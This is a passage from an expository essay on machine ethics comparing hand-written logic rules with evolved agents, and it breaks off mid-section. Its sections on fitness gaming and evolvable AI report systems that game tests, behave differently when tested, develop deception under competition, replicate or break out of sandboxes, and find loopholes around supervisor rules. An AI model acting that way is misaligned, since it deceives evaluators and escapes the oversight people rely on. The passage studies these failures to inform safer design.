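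Costantini argues that proofs completed before deployment are not enough for agents that keep learning, including logic-based ones. She proposes that such agents also check their own behaviour while they run and take countermeasures if they violate a condition the designer specified. Calinescu and colleagues similarly suggest using SLEEC rules as guardrails that monitor a robot's perceptions and decisions and block forbidden actions. Such a guardrail could also work with an evolved network, because checking an action before the network carries it out doesn't require an explanation of why the network chose it.

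## What happens in cases the designers did not foresee?

In an unforeseen case, a machine can fail to answer or give a bad answer. Coverage measures how many cases get an answer, and brittleness measures how badly the answers fail when conditions change. A care robot that hands every unfamiliar situation to a nurse has low coverage but is not very brittle, while one that always acts on its best guess has complete coverage but may be extremely brittle.

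The trolley program's rules cannot loop, so Prolog always answers yes or no when asked whether a named action is permissible. Tit for Tat's three letters specify its move after anything a partner can do in the game, and a neural network produces an output for any input in the right format. The risk in a new case is therefore that any of the three will give a bad answer that looks like a good one.

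### One missing fact

The trolley program contains 11 facts. Suppose the programmer forgets the last one, `means(bridge_man_hit, five_saved)`, and someone types `?- permissible(push).`

Prolog still finds that pushing causes a harm, but `means(bridge_man_hit,G)` now matches nothing. Prolog therefore can't prove `impermissible(push)`, so its answer to whether pushing is permissible changes from no to yes.

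The program gives no warning, and its "yes" looks the same as the one for diverting the trolley. The same thing happens if the program is missing the fact that pushing causes the collision, that the collision is a harm, or that saving the five is a goal. A single omission can make the program forbid an action by mistake only if it removes the action from the list of options. Under negation as failure, the program permits a listed action unless it can prove that the action is forbidden, so gaps in its knowledge tend to make it more permissive.

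One remedy is to deny by default, so that the program has to prove the permission instead:

```
permissible(A) :- option(A), causes(A,H), side_effect(H).
side_effect(side_man_hit).    side_effect(five_hit).
```

This short version works because each option in the program has only one effect. It doesn't use `not`, so deleting a fact can never add a permission. But it also forbids harmless actions that nobody has cleared, such as shouting a warning to the five. If the programmer forgets `side_effect(five_hit)`, even waiting becomes impermissible, yet a robot that does nothing is waiting. Denying by default therefore needs a safe fallback. A care robot can often stop and call a nurse, but the person on the footbridge has no safe option.

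Another remedy is to separate what is false from what is unknown. Answer set programming can do this with classical negation, written as a minus sign:

```
refer(A) :- option(A), causes(A,H), harm(H), goal(G),
            not means(H,G), not -means(H,G).
```

The program now refers an action to a person if it can't prove whether the harm is a means to the goal. It would refer the push if the fact about means were missing. It still wouldn't detect a missing `harm(bridge_man_hit)`, because the rule checks only for missing information about means.

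Dyoub and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello's work on hospital robots. If a robot's automated reasoning fails, it suspends its operation and requests guidance from a person. This is sensible when the robot has time to wait and can detect that its reasoning has failed. The original trolley program, which was missing a fact, would not trigger this safeguard because its reasoning succeeds.

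### What counts as harm?

A program can also have all the facts and still depend on a word whose limits are unclear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers bicycles or a child's electric car. Lawyers can argue about such a case when it comes up, but a programmer has to decide beforehand whether to record a bicycle as a vehicle.

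Suppose a hospital uses the two rules for double effect in a care robot that gives vaccinations. Piercing the patient's skin with a needle is the means of delivering the vaccine. If the programmer lists pierced skin as a harm, the robot refuses to vaccinate anyone. If the programmer leaves it out, the rules don't stop the robot from injecting a patient who has refused.

The programmer could list giving an injection as a harm and make an exception for patients who consent. An unconscious patient can't consent, so emergencies need another exception. Some patients have refused a treatment in advance, which should override the emergency exception unless they later changed their minds. Each exception handles a case someone has thought of, but it also gives the robot another fact to find out, and the program can go wrong when that fact is missing. If an unconscious patient's advance refusal is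 missing from her records, negation as failure treats her as never having refused, and the robot injects her.

Updating lets programmers add exceptions after release, as QUALM did with the rules for rescuing the princess. A new exception can help later patients, but it comes too late for the patient whose treatment revealed the problem. Each new exception also has to fit the existing rules. Tom Powers analysed how a machine might follow Kant's categorical imperative. On one interpretation, the machine would build a coherent system of maxims by adding one at a time, but Dyoub and her colleagues say it is unclear how the machine could make such an update.

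### Rules that leave no answer

Conflicting rules reduce coverage. Suppose a care robot must not leave a patient who has fallen and must not ignore a fire alarm in another room. In answer set programming, this could be:

```
do(stay) :- not do(go).
do(go) :- not do(stay).
:- do(go), fallen.
:- do(stay), alarm.
```

If only a patient falls, the third line rules out going, so the robot stays. If only the alarm sounds, the last line rules out staying, so it goes. If both happen, the solver rules out both options and returns no answer set.

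A conflict between rules is much easier to notice than a missing fact. Tools like the SLEEC toolkit can find such conflicts before release, and a robot can call for help when the solver finds no solution. In Prolog, writing separate rules for `must(stay)` and `must(go)` could hide the same conflict, because both queries would succeed without any warning that the robot can't do both.

Giving the rules priorities restores an answer. Many solvers accept weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a cost:

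```
:~ do(stay), alarm.  [1@2]
:~ do(go), fallen.   [1@1]
```

The number after each `@` is the priority. The solver first minimises the penalty at level 2, so the robot goes to the alarm. This ranking is reasonable if there is a fire, but it also sends the robot to the alarm when the cause is burnt toast and a patient is bleeding on the floor. The programmer could make the priority depend on how serious each emergency is, but would then need rules for judging seriousness.

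The rules in different machines can also conflict. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier point out that an elder-care home may have several robots with different roles and moral rules. One might open a patient's door so that staff can see her, while another keeps closing it to protect her privacy. Checking each program separately would not reveal the problem, because neither contains a contradiction. Nallur and Collier argue that designers who build in the ethics beforehand would have to foresee every such interaction.

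### When evolved agents move

Evolved agents have a similar problem when the conditions that shaped them no longer hold. Suppose reciprocators evolve when the probability of another round, *w*, is 0.9, and a designer then moves them into single encounters. They still cooperate first, lose 1 to each defector and cannot retaliate, so defectors displace them.

With the copying formula and β set to 1, a large population would go from 99% reciprocators to 1% in about 20 generations, if each agent gets one chance to copy per generation on average. Restoring *w* to 0.9 would not necessarily bring the reciprocators back. They do better than defectors only when they make up more than about 6% of the population, so a few survivors or new mutants would usually die out.

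Whether this makes the agents themselves brittle depends on what the designer wanted. If copying stops before release, the reciprocators keep cooperating with strangers at a loss to themselves, which many people would call decent behaviour. If copying continues, the population loses that behaviour. Agents that evolved to always defect in single encounters have a different problem when they meet the same partner for ten rounds. They keep defecting, so they earn nothing from each other when they could have earned 20 each.

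Nallur and Collier propose that artificial agents should develop moral standards that persist across several games. In their design, agents might play 100 rounds of the Minority Game, where players do well by making the less popular choice, and then 100 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents can recognise one another in later games, simulate the consequences of their actions, and bargain over rules of conduct. The proposal includes no results. Varied games should at least expose a habit that works in only one of them, but the designer still chooses the games.

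### Noise and mutation

Errors change the conditions too, even if the game stays the same. After one accidental defection, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting, and another error can restore cooperation or make both defect. If errors keep happening, however rarely, the players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average payoff in a long enough game is then (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1 per round, half what they would earn without errors.

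A more forgiving player avoids most of this loss. If it ignores one defection in three at random, a feud lasts three rounds on average, and a constant defector still earns only 1 per round against it, less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating. Forgiving more than two-thirds of defections would make constant defection profitable. But the three-letter strings can't encode this strategy, because each letter sets a definite move. The strategy could evolve only if the designer had expected errors to matter and included a probability in the encoding.

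Mutation can produce a strategy that the new conditions favour, but it can also sharply alter one that already works, as in the food-sharing robots. Stopping mutation after release keeps the tested behaviour but prevents the population from adapting.

### Gaming the fitness function

Evolved behaviour can also fail under the original conditions if the fitness function rewards something other than what the designer wanted. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, Karl Sims wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could move around, and scored them by their average speed. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and reached a high speed by falling over instead of walking.

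In another case, an evolutionary system had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the items in the output were in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list, which has no items out of order. In a separate experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved solution deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison showed no difference.

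The most worrying example for machine ethics comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to study digital organisms without letting mutations speed up their reproduction. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction in the population still sped up. The organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs, so they survived the test and reproduced quickly elsewhere.

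Ofria then made the inputs in the test match those in the main environment. Some organisms still passed, because they had evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction at random, only some of the time. They were not aware of the test. Selection kept those that happened to behave differently in the test than they did afterwards. A moral test could have the same effect if designers repeatedly discard the agents that fail it and breed from the rest.

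*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a model in which fitness is the sum of two parts, genuine capability and success in manipulating the evaluator. For example, a program with 5 points for capability and 4 for deception beats an honest one with 8 for capability. In the long run, selection maximises both parts. This follows largely from the assumptions that deception always increases fitness and that the two parts evolve independently. If evaluators caught enough deceptive programs and penalised them heavily, deception would reduce fitness instead.

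An experiment with language models suggests that deception can help agents compete. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested six language-model agents in 50 scenarios where agents revised their own strategies while competing. In one illustration, an agent wins no bids at first because its abilities are limited, then wins some after it develops deceptive strategies, although its abilities have not changed. The paper reports that deception arose consistently under competition and that the agents also came to rationalise it. The competition evidently rewarded agents for winning bids without checking well enough whether they could do the work. A designer could change that, but many real markets have the same weakness, so the result is still a useful warning.

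### When other players adapt

Even a moral policy that works as intended can have unexpected results once people adjust to it. Hintze and Adami (2024) studied this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, using a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among the group.

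Suppose there are five players and *r* is 3. If everyone pays 1, each makes a net gain of 2. But each payment adds only 3/5 to the payer's own share, so a player always gains 0.4 by not paying. Free-riding is profitable whenever *r* is less than the size of the group.

The researchers replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents that followed a fixed policy while the players evolved, and compared three such policies. They ran 100 independent experiments for each condition and examined the players after 10,000 generations, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*.

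Under the first, the AI agents always cooperate. Total cooperation rose only because of the AI agents' own cooperation, and the players became no more cooperative. With five players and *r* at 3, each AI agent's payment gives a player another 0.6 whether or not the player pays, so the player still gains 0.4 by not paying.

Under the second, each player sets how often its neighbouring AI agents cooperate. Since the AI agents make the payments when they cooperate, the players evolved to make them cooperate while defecting themselves. The point at which players began to cooperate did not move, and the AI agents' payments could still raise the total, so The Brighter Side of News overstates the result when it says this "backfired".

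Only the third policy, under which AI agents mimic the player, made a difference. Suppose one of a player's four neighbours is a mimic. If the player pays, so does the mimic, and the two payments together return 1.2 to the player for a cost of 1. More generally, if a share ρ of a player's *k* neighbours are mimics, cooperation is profitable when

$$r \ge \frac{k+1}{\rho k + 1}$$

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 without mimics to 2.5 when a quarter are mimics and to 1 when all are. The experiments matched the formula that gives these thresholds.

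The result supports reciprocity over unconditional niceness, but the mimics have unusual advantages. They instantly and perfectly copy the player's tendency to cooperate, and they don't mistake an accident for a choice. They also defect whenever the player does, which could be unacceptable in a care robot whose patient is rude or can't contribute anything.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) discusses a 2024 study by Zimmaro and colleagues, who put two kinds of AI agent into a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Samaritan agents help everyone, and discriminating agents help only cooperative partners. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, Samaritans leave defectors 1 point ahead of cooperators, however many Samaritans there are. Discriminating agents give a cooperator 2 points and a defector nothing, so cooperation becomes the better strategy once discriminating agents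 make up more than a third of the population.

Zimmaro and colleagues found that discriminating agents promoted more cooperation than Samaritans when payoffs strongly influenced copying, and that Samaritans promoted more when the influence was weak. This makes sense if people can copy the AI agents, because a generous agent can attract imitators when payoffs matter little, even though it earns less. An engineer would need to know how people in a particular setting learn from one another before choosing between the two kinds of agent.

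### Could moral AI reduce the demand for itself?

In Ao and Wu's model, people choose whether to act through an unconstrained AI or a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and each person can see which kind the other is using. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but defect if they expect their partner to.

Suppose the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and the extra satisfaction is worth 2. Without AI, conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because they can't tell whom to trust. If they make up 40%, everyone defects and earns 0. Moral AI lets some of them prove they will cooperate. In equilibrium, a quarter of the population uses it, and other conditional cooperators cooperate with those users.

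Selfish people can see the same commitment and take advantage of it. They now earn 0.75 on average, while conditional cooperators earn about 0.31, not counting the extra satisfaction. If higher earnings make a type more common, the selfish type spreads until only 20% of people are conditional cooperators, at which point nobody wants moral AI any more. Without moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

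Small imperfections shift this end point in opposite directions. If people can identify their partner's AI only 80% of the time, adoption ends at 25%, because people trust a commitment less when they can't see it. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, it stays attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further. With a 10% chance of this, adoption ends at about 19%.

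Letting people refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI can prevent the decline. Everyone, including selfish people, may then adopt moral AI and earn a payoff of 2. But the model also has equilibria in which selfish people keep their advantage despite this right to refuse.

The paper contains no data on real users, and people's preferences may not follow their earnings. Its moral AI is also an unconditional cooperator, and Danielson thought such players allowed defectors to survive. The model is therefore a stronger argument against AI that can't protect its user from exploitation than against moral AI in general.

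### AI systems that evolve

In the models of adapting players, people decide what the AI does and only the players evolve. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the journal *PNAS* about AI systems that may soon evolve too. In their abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, where people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where systems copy themselves in an open environment and whatever copies itself best becomes more common. They argue that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

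One example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody wrote a fitness function for it, yet parasites evolved.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises why the researchers think such systems would be hard to stop. Any imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it. Suppose 1% of copies have a trait that a filter misses, and the filter deletes 99% of the rest. Of 1,000 copies, about 10 with the trait and 10 without it survive, so about half of the remaining population has the trait. After a second round, about 99% does.

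The researchers also think AI might become harder to control because developers select it for cognitive ability, whereas farmers bred livestock for traits such as milk and wool that didn't have this effect. AI could evolve faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned. It could do harm without being as intelligent as a person, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The researchers recommend keeping AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control and treating variants of a model as genetic material.

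The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. One of the team's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves. Boudry points out that the agents' success depends on benchmarks that people chose, which makes this breeding. He says users who select models for engagement or crime may do a lot of harm, but they too are breeding for traits people want. He also compares runaway AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a catastrophe.

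In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeding can go wrong too. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this isn't yet evolution, but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Because the stakes are high, they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

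In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding the genes. He thinks the precautionary principle ignores the benefits lost by giving up a technology, citing opposition to nuclear power as an example. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because their own future copies don't depend on the deception working. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

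In Ofria's experiment, the organisms evolved to behave differently in his test even though a person chose which ones to delete. That supports Müller and his colleagues' doubts about judging systems by their behaviour. But the organisms were already copying themselves thousands of times, which Boudry says today's AI systems don't do in the wild. The agents in *Evolving Deception* kept deceptive strategies because they worked, but only in a competition that researchers had set up. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, but evolution would also require copies that differ from one another, pass on their differences and survive at different rates.

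Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to assess how close a system is to evolving. They would check whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. Developers would keep records of each system's lineage, as breeders do. The letter doesn't give numerical thresholds, but its questions are more useful to a regulator than asking whether AI is "evolving", because a company could answer each one for a particular product.

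The table lists the main failures of both approaches. An evolved agent that contains readable rules can also have the problems shown under rule encoding.

| Approach | Failure | How visible it is | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule encoding** | A missing fact removes a prohibition | Hidden, because the program gives a normal answer | Deny by default, or refer unknowns to a person |
| **Rule encoding** | A vague term covers too much or too little | Visible when someone disputes a verdict | Let a person judge borderline cases |
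| **Rule encoding** | Nobody has written the exception a case needs | Usually visible only after a bad decision | Update the rules |
| **Rule encoding** | Two rules conflict | Visible if the solver finds no answer set, but Prolog may hide it | Set priorities, or refer the case to a person |
| **Evolutionary** | Agents move to conditions they did not evolve in | Hidden in the agents' code, but visible in their results | Evolve and test them under varied conditions |
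| **Evolutionary** | Agents game the fitness function | Hidden from anyone who looks only at scores | Watch the behaviour, change the score and run the search again |
| **Evolutionary** | Errors start feuds | Visible as falling payoffs | Include errors in the simulation and allow forgiveness |
| **Evolutionary** | Mutations change behaviour after release | Hidden until a variant spreads | Stop unsupervised copying and test new variants |
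| **Both** | People or other agents adapt to a fixed policy | Often slow to appear | Make help conditional, or allow users to refuse a partner |

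## How have rules and evolution been combined?

Hand-written moral rules fail when a case needs an exception that nobody wrote, and an evolved agent can fail because selection rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers have tried to use each approach to correct the other's failures, and have also combined rules with non-evolutionary learning. The combinations differ mainly in whether the rules come from a person, a set of judged cases or an evolutionary search.

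### Rules learned from cases

It can be easier to say what a nurse should do in one case than to state a rule that covers it. Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logic rules from examples and background knowledge. The trainer supplies positive examples, where the conclusion holds, and negative ones, where it doesn't. The computer looks for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

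The team behind Jeremy, the utilitarian advice program, used this method in a later system, MedEthEx. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the dilemma MedEthEx handles, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx scores both actions on three duties, which are to prevent harm, to improve the patient's life and to respect the patient's autonomy. It then subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. These are the four cases the team used for training:

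| Case | Right action | Harm prevented | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| **2.** Refuses medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| **3.** Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
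| **4.** Refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

A positive number means the duty favours the right action. Swapping the two actions reverses all the signs, so each case also supplies a negative example.

The program has to learn when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. A simplified run could start with cases 1 and 3:

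1. Begin with a rule under which any action supersedes any other. It sets a minimum of −4 for each duty, the lowest possible difference, so it covers both cases and both of their reversed versions.
2. Raise the minimum for autonomy to 3. This excludes both reversed versions, but it also excludes case 3.
3. Keep that rule for case 1 and start a second one for case 3. A minimum of −1 for harm excludes case 3 reversed, and a minimum of −2 for autonomy excludes case 1 reversed.
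4. Add case 2. Its reversed version scores 0, 2 and −2, so the second rule wrongly covers it. Raise that rule's minimum for harm to 1.

In Prolog, the two rules would look something like this:

```
supersedes(A,B) :- autonomy(A,B,D), D >= 3.
supersedes(A,B) :- harm_prevented(A,B,H), H >= 1,
                   autonomy(A,B,D), D >= -2.
```

They match two of the four rules that MedEthEx learned. Under the first, the worker accepts any fully autonomous refusal. Under the second, the worker tries again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would probably lead to harm. The other two cover cases 2 and 4. Under the four rules together, the worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

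The four rules give exactly one answer for each of the dilemma's 18 possible combinations of scores. From four judgements, the team got a complete policy that a nurse could read in a few seconds.

A simpler learner might give each duty a weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues rejected this because it can't represent how the duties interact. Cases 1 and 3 show the problem. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *b*), and case 3 requires *h* + *b* to be greater than *a*. Together they require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if respecting autonomy counts in an action's favour. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum, but no set of weights with a positive *a* fits both cases. The smallest lifeboat network, which also adds up weighted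 numbers, would fail on them too.

When a program learns from cases, nobody has to state the principle in advance, and the result is still readable. However, the moral content comes from the labels, which the team took from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from its own ethicist. If they had labelled case 2 "try again", the policy would be more paternalistic, and the program could not have detected the difference. Someone also has to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest question in a real case. MedEthEx helps by presenting the user with a series of questions.

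A successor called EthEl is similar to the example of the care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication and can notify an overseer if they refuse. They also report that the Andersons have run it on Nao, a small humanoid robot.

### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties, but *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general system that starts with none. An ethicist enters a case and says which of its features matter and which action is right. The system then infers a duty to increase or reduce each of those features.

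GenEth also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the description leaves something out. In the latter case, the ethicist has to add a feature or use a wider range of scores. This partly answers the particularist's worry that one more fact could overturn any verdict, though GenEth can show that a fact is missing only after someone enters a case where it matters.

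One test domain was a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, GenEth learned a principle with five alternative clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people.

Neither clause includes the consideration that the other depends on. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control would keep the car in the lane and hit the child. The first clause ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone, and the second ranks it below. The principle therefore contradicts itself here, although it is consistent with all six training cases. Adding this case would make GenEth tighten the first clause, and Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the principle, but someone has to think of such a case before a car encounters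 it.

GenEth's developers evaluated it by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains and comparing their answers with the system's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

This is better evidence than most systems in machine ethics have, but it overstates GenEth's performance for two reasons. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had trained on. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with every answer. Without her, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The most disputed domain was whether to accept a patient's refusal, which MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons reply that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists really disagree. That limit is reasonable, but it excludes many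 of the cases where a hospital would most like advice.

### Teaching a chatbot what not to say

Company codes of conduct require staff to be honest without specifying what that means in a sales conversation. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) tried to supply that detail for a customer-service chatbot. They wrote a few general rules in answer set programming and used inductive logic programming to learn the detailed ones, one case at a time.

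In the first case, the chatbot claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks this as unethical. From this single case, the program forms the rule that every answer is unethical. The second case is an acceptable answer supported by evidence, so the program narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. After two more cases, it has a second rule, against spreading false beliefs.

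In the fourth case, the answer exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer marks it as acceptable. No rule that fits this one label can forbid all exploitation of emotions. Yet Dyoub and her colleagues say in the same paper that it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness. To learn that, the program would need another fact that separates a touching advertisement from a manipulative one.

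The experiment used a small set of invented examples, and the researchers left testing in real conversations for later. In their 2020 paper, they argue that the method suits ethics because it can learn from few examples, and that any rules a machine generates should need ethicists' approval. They also cite an experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which people couldn't work out a concept from the data but could apply it after reading the rule that inductive logic programming had produced. If that also holds for moral concepts, such systems could help ethicists find the principle behind their own verdicts.

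All of these systems learn from labelled judgements. They are partly bottom-up, but they aren't evolutionary because they have no population in which agents earn payoffs and successful strategies spread.

### Evolution that writes readable rules

Genetic programming applies selection directly to rules, as Danielson did when he evolved players of the kind he had once written by hand. Suppose two programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma are:

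- If your partner cooperated last time, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.
- If this is the first round, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The first program defects in the opening round because its partner hasn't cooperated yet, so two copies of it never cooperate. The second cooperates once and then always defects. Crossover can replace the last instruction of the second program with the whole of the first, producing Tit for Tat as a readable program that no person wrote.

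Evolved programs tend to accumulate instructions that have no effect, such as a second check for the first round inside a branch that only runs in later rounds. Selection doesn't remove these instructions unless the fitness function penalises length.

Language models make it possible to evolve principles written in ordinary prose, because they can rewrite a principle so that it still makes sense. Random cuts work for code but would turn an English sentence into nonsense. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes language models as intelligent mutation operators. Its examples include FunSearch, which evolved programs that made progress on the cap set problem in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for algorithms. According to the paper, nobody had yet used these techniques to discover norms of behaviour for groups of agents.

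A search for written norms might start with a language model drafting several short constitutions. Each group of agents would then act with one of these in its instructions. A program would score the groups, keep the constitutions that did well, and have the model revise or merge them. Some searches run several populations ("islands") separately so that one early success doesn't take over everywhere. Another technique, MAP-Elites, keeps the best candidate of each type, so it could keep both the best strict constitution and the best lenient one, even if the strict one scores higher.

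Written principles can still fit their training conditions too closely. Suppose the score comes from ten-round games against Tit for Tat, with the usual benefit of 3 and cost of 1. The principle "start by cooperating, then treat your partner as it last treated you" earns 20. If the model adds "but always defect in round ten", the score rises to 21 because the partner cannot retaliate, so selection keeps the addition.

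In a 20-round game, the same defection starts mutual retaliation that lasts for the second half, so the revised principle earns 31 while the original earns 40. A search that scored candidates on games of varying length would probably have rejected the addition, and a person who read it would have seen the problem immediately.

Agents can also write their own rules by discussing them. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares such deliberation with evolutionary search as a way to design constitutions for groups of agents. It notes that unstructured debates among language models persistently drift from their original problem. An external search avoids this drift because its scoring stays fixed, but it can't detect when that scoring omits something the agents would have mentioned.

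*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes EvolutionaryAgent, a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a compromise between letting social norms evolve at random and intervening at every step. The survey also describes a simulation in which researchers controlled how vengeful and bold each agent was. By talking to one another, the agents developed metanorms, or norms about enforcing other norms, such as a rule that people should punish those who let offenders off.

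A norm that lasts may still be unfair, as the Reds and Blues showed. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) therefore proposes a different way to combine rules and evolution. The project, led by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, will test mechanisms from human societies on populations of AI agents and then judge the resulting norms against explicit standards of fairness. One possible standard is contractualism, which bases right and wrong on what the people affected could agree to.

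If the project works as planned, it would use selection to find which norms can survive and a written standard to judge which of those are acceptable. Partisanship between Reds and Blues would survive selection but presumably not meet the standard. People would still have to choose and defend that standard.

### Rules that limit a learner

People can also write the rules themselves and let an agent learn everything else. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, arrange methods on a continuum by how much of the morality people specify. Logic rules that an agent simply obeys are at one end, and learning under safety constraints is close to them. Methods that infer preferences from human behaviour without stating any principle are at the other end. Tennant and colleagues argue that most existing methods sit near one end or the other,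 and that the middle deserves more attention.

A logical supervisor belongs near the hard-coded end. The learner ranks its options by the reward it expects, the supervisor removes any that the rules forbid, and the learner takes the highest-ranked one left. In the footbridge case, a learner rewarded for the net number of lives saved values pushing the man at 4 and waiting at 0. If the two-rule trolley program is the supervisor, it removes the push and the learner waits.

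The supervisor prevents the learner from taking any action the program can identify as forbidden, however the learner was trained. But a learner is more likely than a hand-written agent to find gaps in the rules. Suppose the supervisor contains only `impermissible(push)`, and the bridge also has a switch that drops the man into the trolley's path. The switch saves the same number of lives, so a learner that explores its options will find it, even without understanding the ban or intending to get round it. The general rule about harm as a means would block both actions, provided that someone had entered the right facts about the switch.

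Running the supervisor during training gives the learner practice with the actions it still allows. If engineers add the supervisor only afterwards, the learner may have to fall back on an action it has hardly ever tried.

Designers can also change the reward instead of forbidding an action. Tennant and colleagues call this an intrinsic reward, because the agent receives it for following a moral framework rather than for succeeding at the task. A penalty of 6 for using someone as a means would reduce the value of pushing from 4 to −2, so the learner would wait. If the trolley threatened ten people instead of five, however, pushing would be worth 9 − 6 = 3, and the learner would push. A supervisor would forbid the push however many people were threatened. Someone who thinks pushing is justified when it saves enough lives might prefer the penalty, but would have to specify how many are enough.

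Moral rewards can also have unexpected effects in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a learner that considers only the current round receives a penalty of 2 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time. Defecting normally earns 1 more than cooperating, so with the penalty it earns 1 less against such a partner. The designer might expect the learner to learn Tit for Tat.

In the first round, though, the partner has no last move, so the penalty doesn't apply and the learner defects. When two such learners play each other, both defect at the start. Neither then has a cooperator to betray, so they can keep defecting for the whole game without ever being penalised. If the designer keeps the same principle but treats a new partner as someone who has just cooperated, both learners cooperate from the start and earn 2 per round.

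The agents in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* learn from moral rewards that researchers chose. Tennant and colleagues hope that hybrids will be adaptable and easier to control and interpret. A moral reward makes the agent's goal easier to interpret and a supervisor makes forbidden actions easier to control, but neither makes the learned part of the agent readable.

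Tennant and her colleagues also cite an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton that counts against supervisors. If ethical reasoning is a separate component, someone can remove it and leave the agent's other abilities intact. Railton thinks an agent would be more robust if it learned ethics together with everything else. But a separate component is much easier to verify, so a hospital that wants proofs may accept the risk of removal and restrict who can change the software.

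### Reasoning agents in an evolving population

Pereira and Saptawijaya propose putting agents that reason with logic programs into an evolving population. This goes further than adding rules to a learner, because it would let researchers study which kinds of reasoning survive.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such an agent might contain these two lines:

```
defect(P) :- defected_last(P), not excused(P).
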